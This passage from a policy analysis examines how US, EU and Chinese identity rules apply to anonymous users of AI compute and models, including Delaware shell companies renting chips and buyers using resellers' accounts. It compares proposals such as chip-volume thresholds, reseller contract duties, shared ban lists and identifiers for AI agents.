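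In one narrow case, under the January 2026 conditions for selling certain chips to China, a remote user's identity could pass from the data centre to the chip seller and then to Commerce. But the data centre screens mainly for people on US prohibited lists or with ties to foreign militaries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), so it could miss an ordinary fraudster.

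The November rule also covers computing that a data centre provides "directly or indirectly" to Chinese-headquartered companies, so a data centre that sells to a reseller has to ask whether such companies are among the reseller's customers. It will probably do this through a contract that requires the reseller to disclose or exclude them. But the data centre needs to learn only where a customer's parent company is based and how much computing the customer uses, and the reseller could report both without naming any individuals.

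Even under the unfinished 2024 draft, a US provider would not necessarily have learned the names of a foreign reseller's customers. The reseller would have had to identify them but would have kept their details in its own files, and the provider would have seen the reseller's written procedures.

No comparable rule exists for a person who uses a model through a reseller's account. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid resale of their least restricted security tiers, so this buyer gets the ordinary model with its usual refusals. For all other access, whether anyone asks for the buyer's name depends on the developer's contract with the reseller. The EU's AI Act could require the developer to report a serious incident caused by the buyer, but the developer could do so without knowing who the buyer was.

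### China's real-name rules

China, by contrast, requires identification of nearly everyone who uses an online service. Under its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, companies that offer internet access, phone service, posting or messaging must obtain users' real identities and refuse service to anyone who does not provide them. The law also requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months and help the police. Since January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", a Chinese legal term for AI-generated text, images, sound and video, have required providers to verify users by a mobile number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or a government identity service.

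China's law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, covers the routes that US law leaves open. It requires customers of cloud, server hosting and proxy services to give their real identities, whatever their nationality and however little they use. A cloud company would have to identify a shell company that became its customer, and a reseller operating as a proxy would have to identify its buyer. The law also forbids people to sell or rent out their phone cards, payment accounts or online accounts, or to help someone else pass an identity check.

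China has also moved in the opposite direction from the United States on disclosing company ownership. In November 2024 it began requiring companies to report their beneficial owners to the authorities, though many small firms that individuals own directly are exempt.

These rules make anonymity harder but still possible. Many services verify a user only through a phone number, so a number registered to someone else is often enough to avoid identification. After China restricted children's online gaming to a few hours a week in 2021, some children rented adults' accounts. Operators in the AI proxy market that Qian described similarly depend on accounts and passport checks in other people's names. Many large scam operations aimed at Chinese victims have also worked from Myanmar and Cambodia, where Chinese real-name rules do not apply.

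Still, Chinese police often have a record that American police lack, because a user who pays a proxy through WeChat or Alipay normally leaves a verified name with the payment company. The same records let the authorities identify critics and people who read forbidden material, which is a strong reason not to copy the whole system. In July 2025 China introduced a voluntary national online identity, a code that lets people prove who they are to a website without giving it their name. The code protects users from careless companies, but the state can still connect it to the person. A democracy could use a similar code and require a warrant to reveal the name behind it.

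### Proposals to close the gaps

No single published proposal seems to address both shell companies and resellers' customers. Most were written for other purposes, such as catching secret training runs or foreign hackers.

The 1,000-chip threshold suggested in *Deployment Corrections* would miss the shell company, which rents only 200. A threshold of 100 chips would catch it, and providers could apply that threshold using their billing records. But the company could then avoid it by renting 50 chips from each of four providers. A volume threshold also works badly for the reseller's customer, because the model's developer sees only the reseller's total use. The law would have to make resellers measure each customer's use and carry out the check themselves.

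Governments could instead make identity checks depend on what a model can do, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for hacking tools. This suits hosted models, because the developer controls which requests the model accepts. It would stop the reseller's customer from getting the most dangerous capabilities anonymously, but would not affect a scam that needs only friendly conversation. The shell company would avoid the checks entirely, because it chose an open-weight model and the company renting it the chips cannot normally tell which model it runs.

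The most direct way to identify the reseller's customer is through resale contracts. A developer could require each reseller to verify its buyers, keep their names and impose the same terms on any further reseller. The January 2026 chip conditions already use this approach, but nobody supervises AI resellers the way regulators supervise the institutions whose checks a bank may rely on. Without audits, a dishonest reseller could collect false names and avoid the cost of checking that honest resellers would bear. These terms would not affect the shell company unless it rented through a reseller or resold the chips.

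*From Compute to Coercion*, a legal paper, examines how governments could regulate the infrastructure behind state-backed influence campaigns and cyber operations too small to count as uses of force, including when models are in use. It proposes matching a provider's duties to how severe and likely the harm is, what the provider knows, and how much control it has over the customer. The possible duties include identifying customers, preserving records, reporting defined high-risk activity and suspending access.

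For the reseller's customer, this approach would probably give the most responsibility to the developer, which can read the prompts, and some to the reseller, which can find the buyer. The company renting chips to the shell would know less, so it might only have to identify the customer and keep the records. That division makes sense, but a regulator would still have to turn it into fixed rules, since a small provider can hardly calculate the likelihood of harm for every account.

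Companies could also share the identities of people they have banned, going further than the technical indicators Anthropic already shares. The Stored Communications Act is less of an obstacle here because it limits sharing customer records, as opposed to the content of communications, only with governments. Antitrust law is a larger concern. US law protects banks that share information about suspected money laundering with one another, and Congress could create a similar protection for AI companies.

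A shared list would have to name people as well as companies. Forming another Delaware company costs a few hundred dollars, so banning a shell company would delay its owner by perhaps a day. Banning the owner would work better, but only where providers verify ownership. When a customer buys access through a reseller, the list would usually name the reseller instead of the customer. A person wrongly banned by one provider could also lose access to all of them, so providers would need a shared appeals process.

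A different idea is to identify AI agents themselves. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that an agent carry an identifier when it deals with a website or another agent. The identifier would show that an AI is involved and could link to information about the model, the instance and whoever is responsible for it. A developer could attach one to everything the reseller's customer does, and the reseller could connect it to the buyer. The shell company controls its own software and could leave the identifier out. Leaving it out would matter only if banks, dating apps and other services refused unidentified agents, and even then a scammer would have the model pose as a human.

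| Proposal | Delaware shell company renting 200 chips | Person using a reseller's account |
|---|---|---|
| Check above 1,000 chips | Missed | Missed |
| Check above 100 chips | Caught, unless it splits the order | Missed, unless resellers measure each buyer |
| Check for dangerous capabilities | Missed, since it runs an open-weight model | Blocked from restricted capabilities only |
| Duties passed down resale contracts | Missed, unless it rents through a reseller | Caught, if the reseller is honest |
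| Shared list of banned identities | Caught only if providers verify owners | Usually catches the reseller instead |
| Identifiers for AI agents | Easily avoided | Useful if the reseller links them to buyers |

The two customers need different remedies. For the shell company, the most useful combination is a modest volume threshold, an ownership check that applies to Americans, and a way for providers to recognise when customers share an owner. Egan and Heim proposed a light check for everyone and a thorough one for larger customers, which could be adapted here with a much lower upper threshold than they chose for training. For the reseller's customer, verified resellers and permanent user codes would help more than any threshold.

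### Moving abroad or buying chips

Watkins warned in 2024 that the proposed identity checks could drive business from American cloud companies to foreign competitors. Honest customers may leave because the checks are slow or intrusive, and dishonest ones may leave to avoid being identified. There appears to be no good measurement of how many of either would go.

The person using a reseller's account has the fewest alternatives. Only a few companies offer the leading American models, and moving to a foreign cloud does not help if the developer applies the same terms there. This person would have to find a less careful reseller, steal an account, or accept a different model.

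The shell company could move its open-weight model to a data centre in another country within days. The November rule would not stop it, because 200 H100s are about a quarter of the limit. If only the United States adopted inference checks, they would mainly inconvenience the least determined criminals. An agreement among the countries with the largest cloud industries would leave criminals fewer places to go, though foreign providers would have an incentive to stay outside it.

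Buying the chips is harder than renting them, but possible. At about $30,000 for an H100, a typical price in 2024, 200 of them would cost $6 million, or roughly eight months' rent, before servers, power and staff. Few criminals would invest that much in equipment the police could seize. A small operation needs far less, since a single H100 can run nearly 200 instances of gpt-oss-120b, and an American can buy one domestically without an export licence. Any threshold low enough to catch such an operation on rented chips would give its owner a reason to buy instead. Investigators would then lose the billing records that cloud companies now keep, though no law requires them to.
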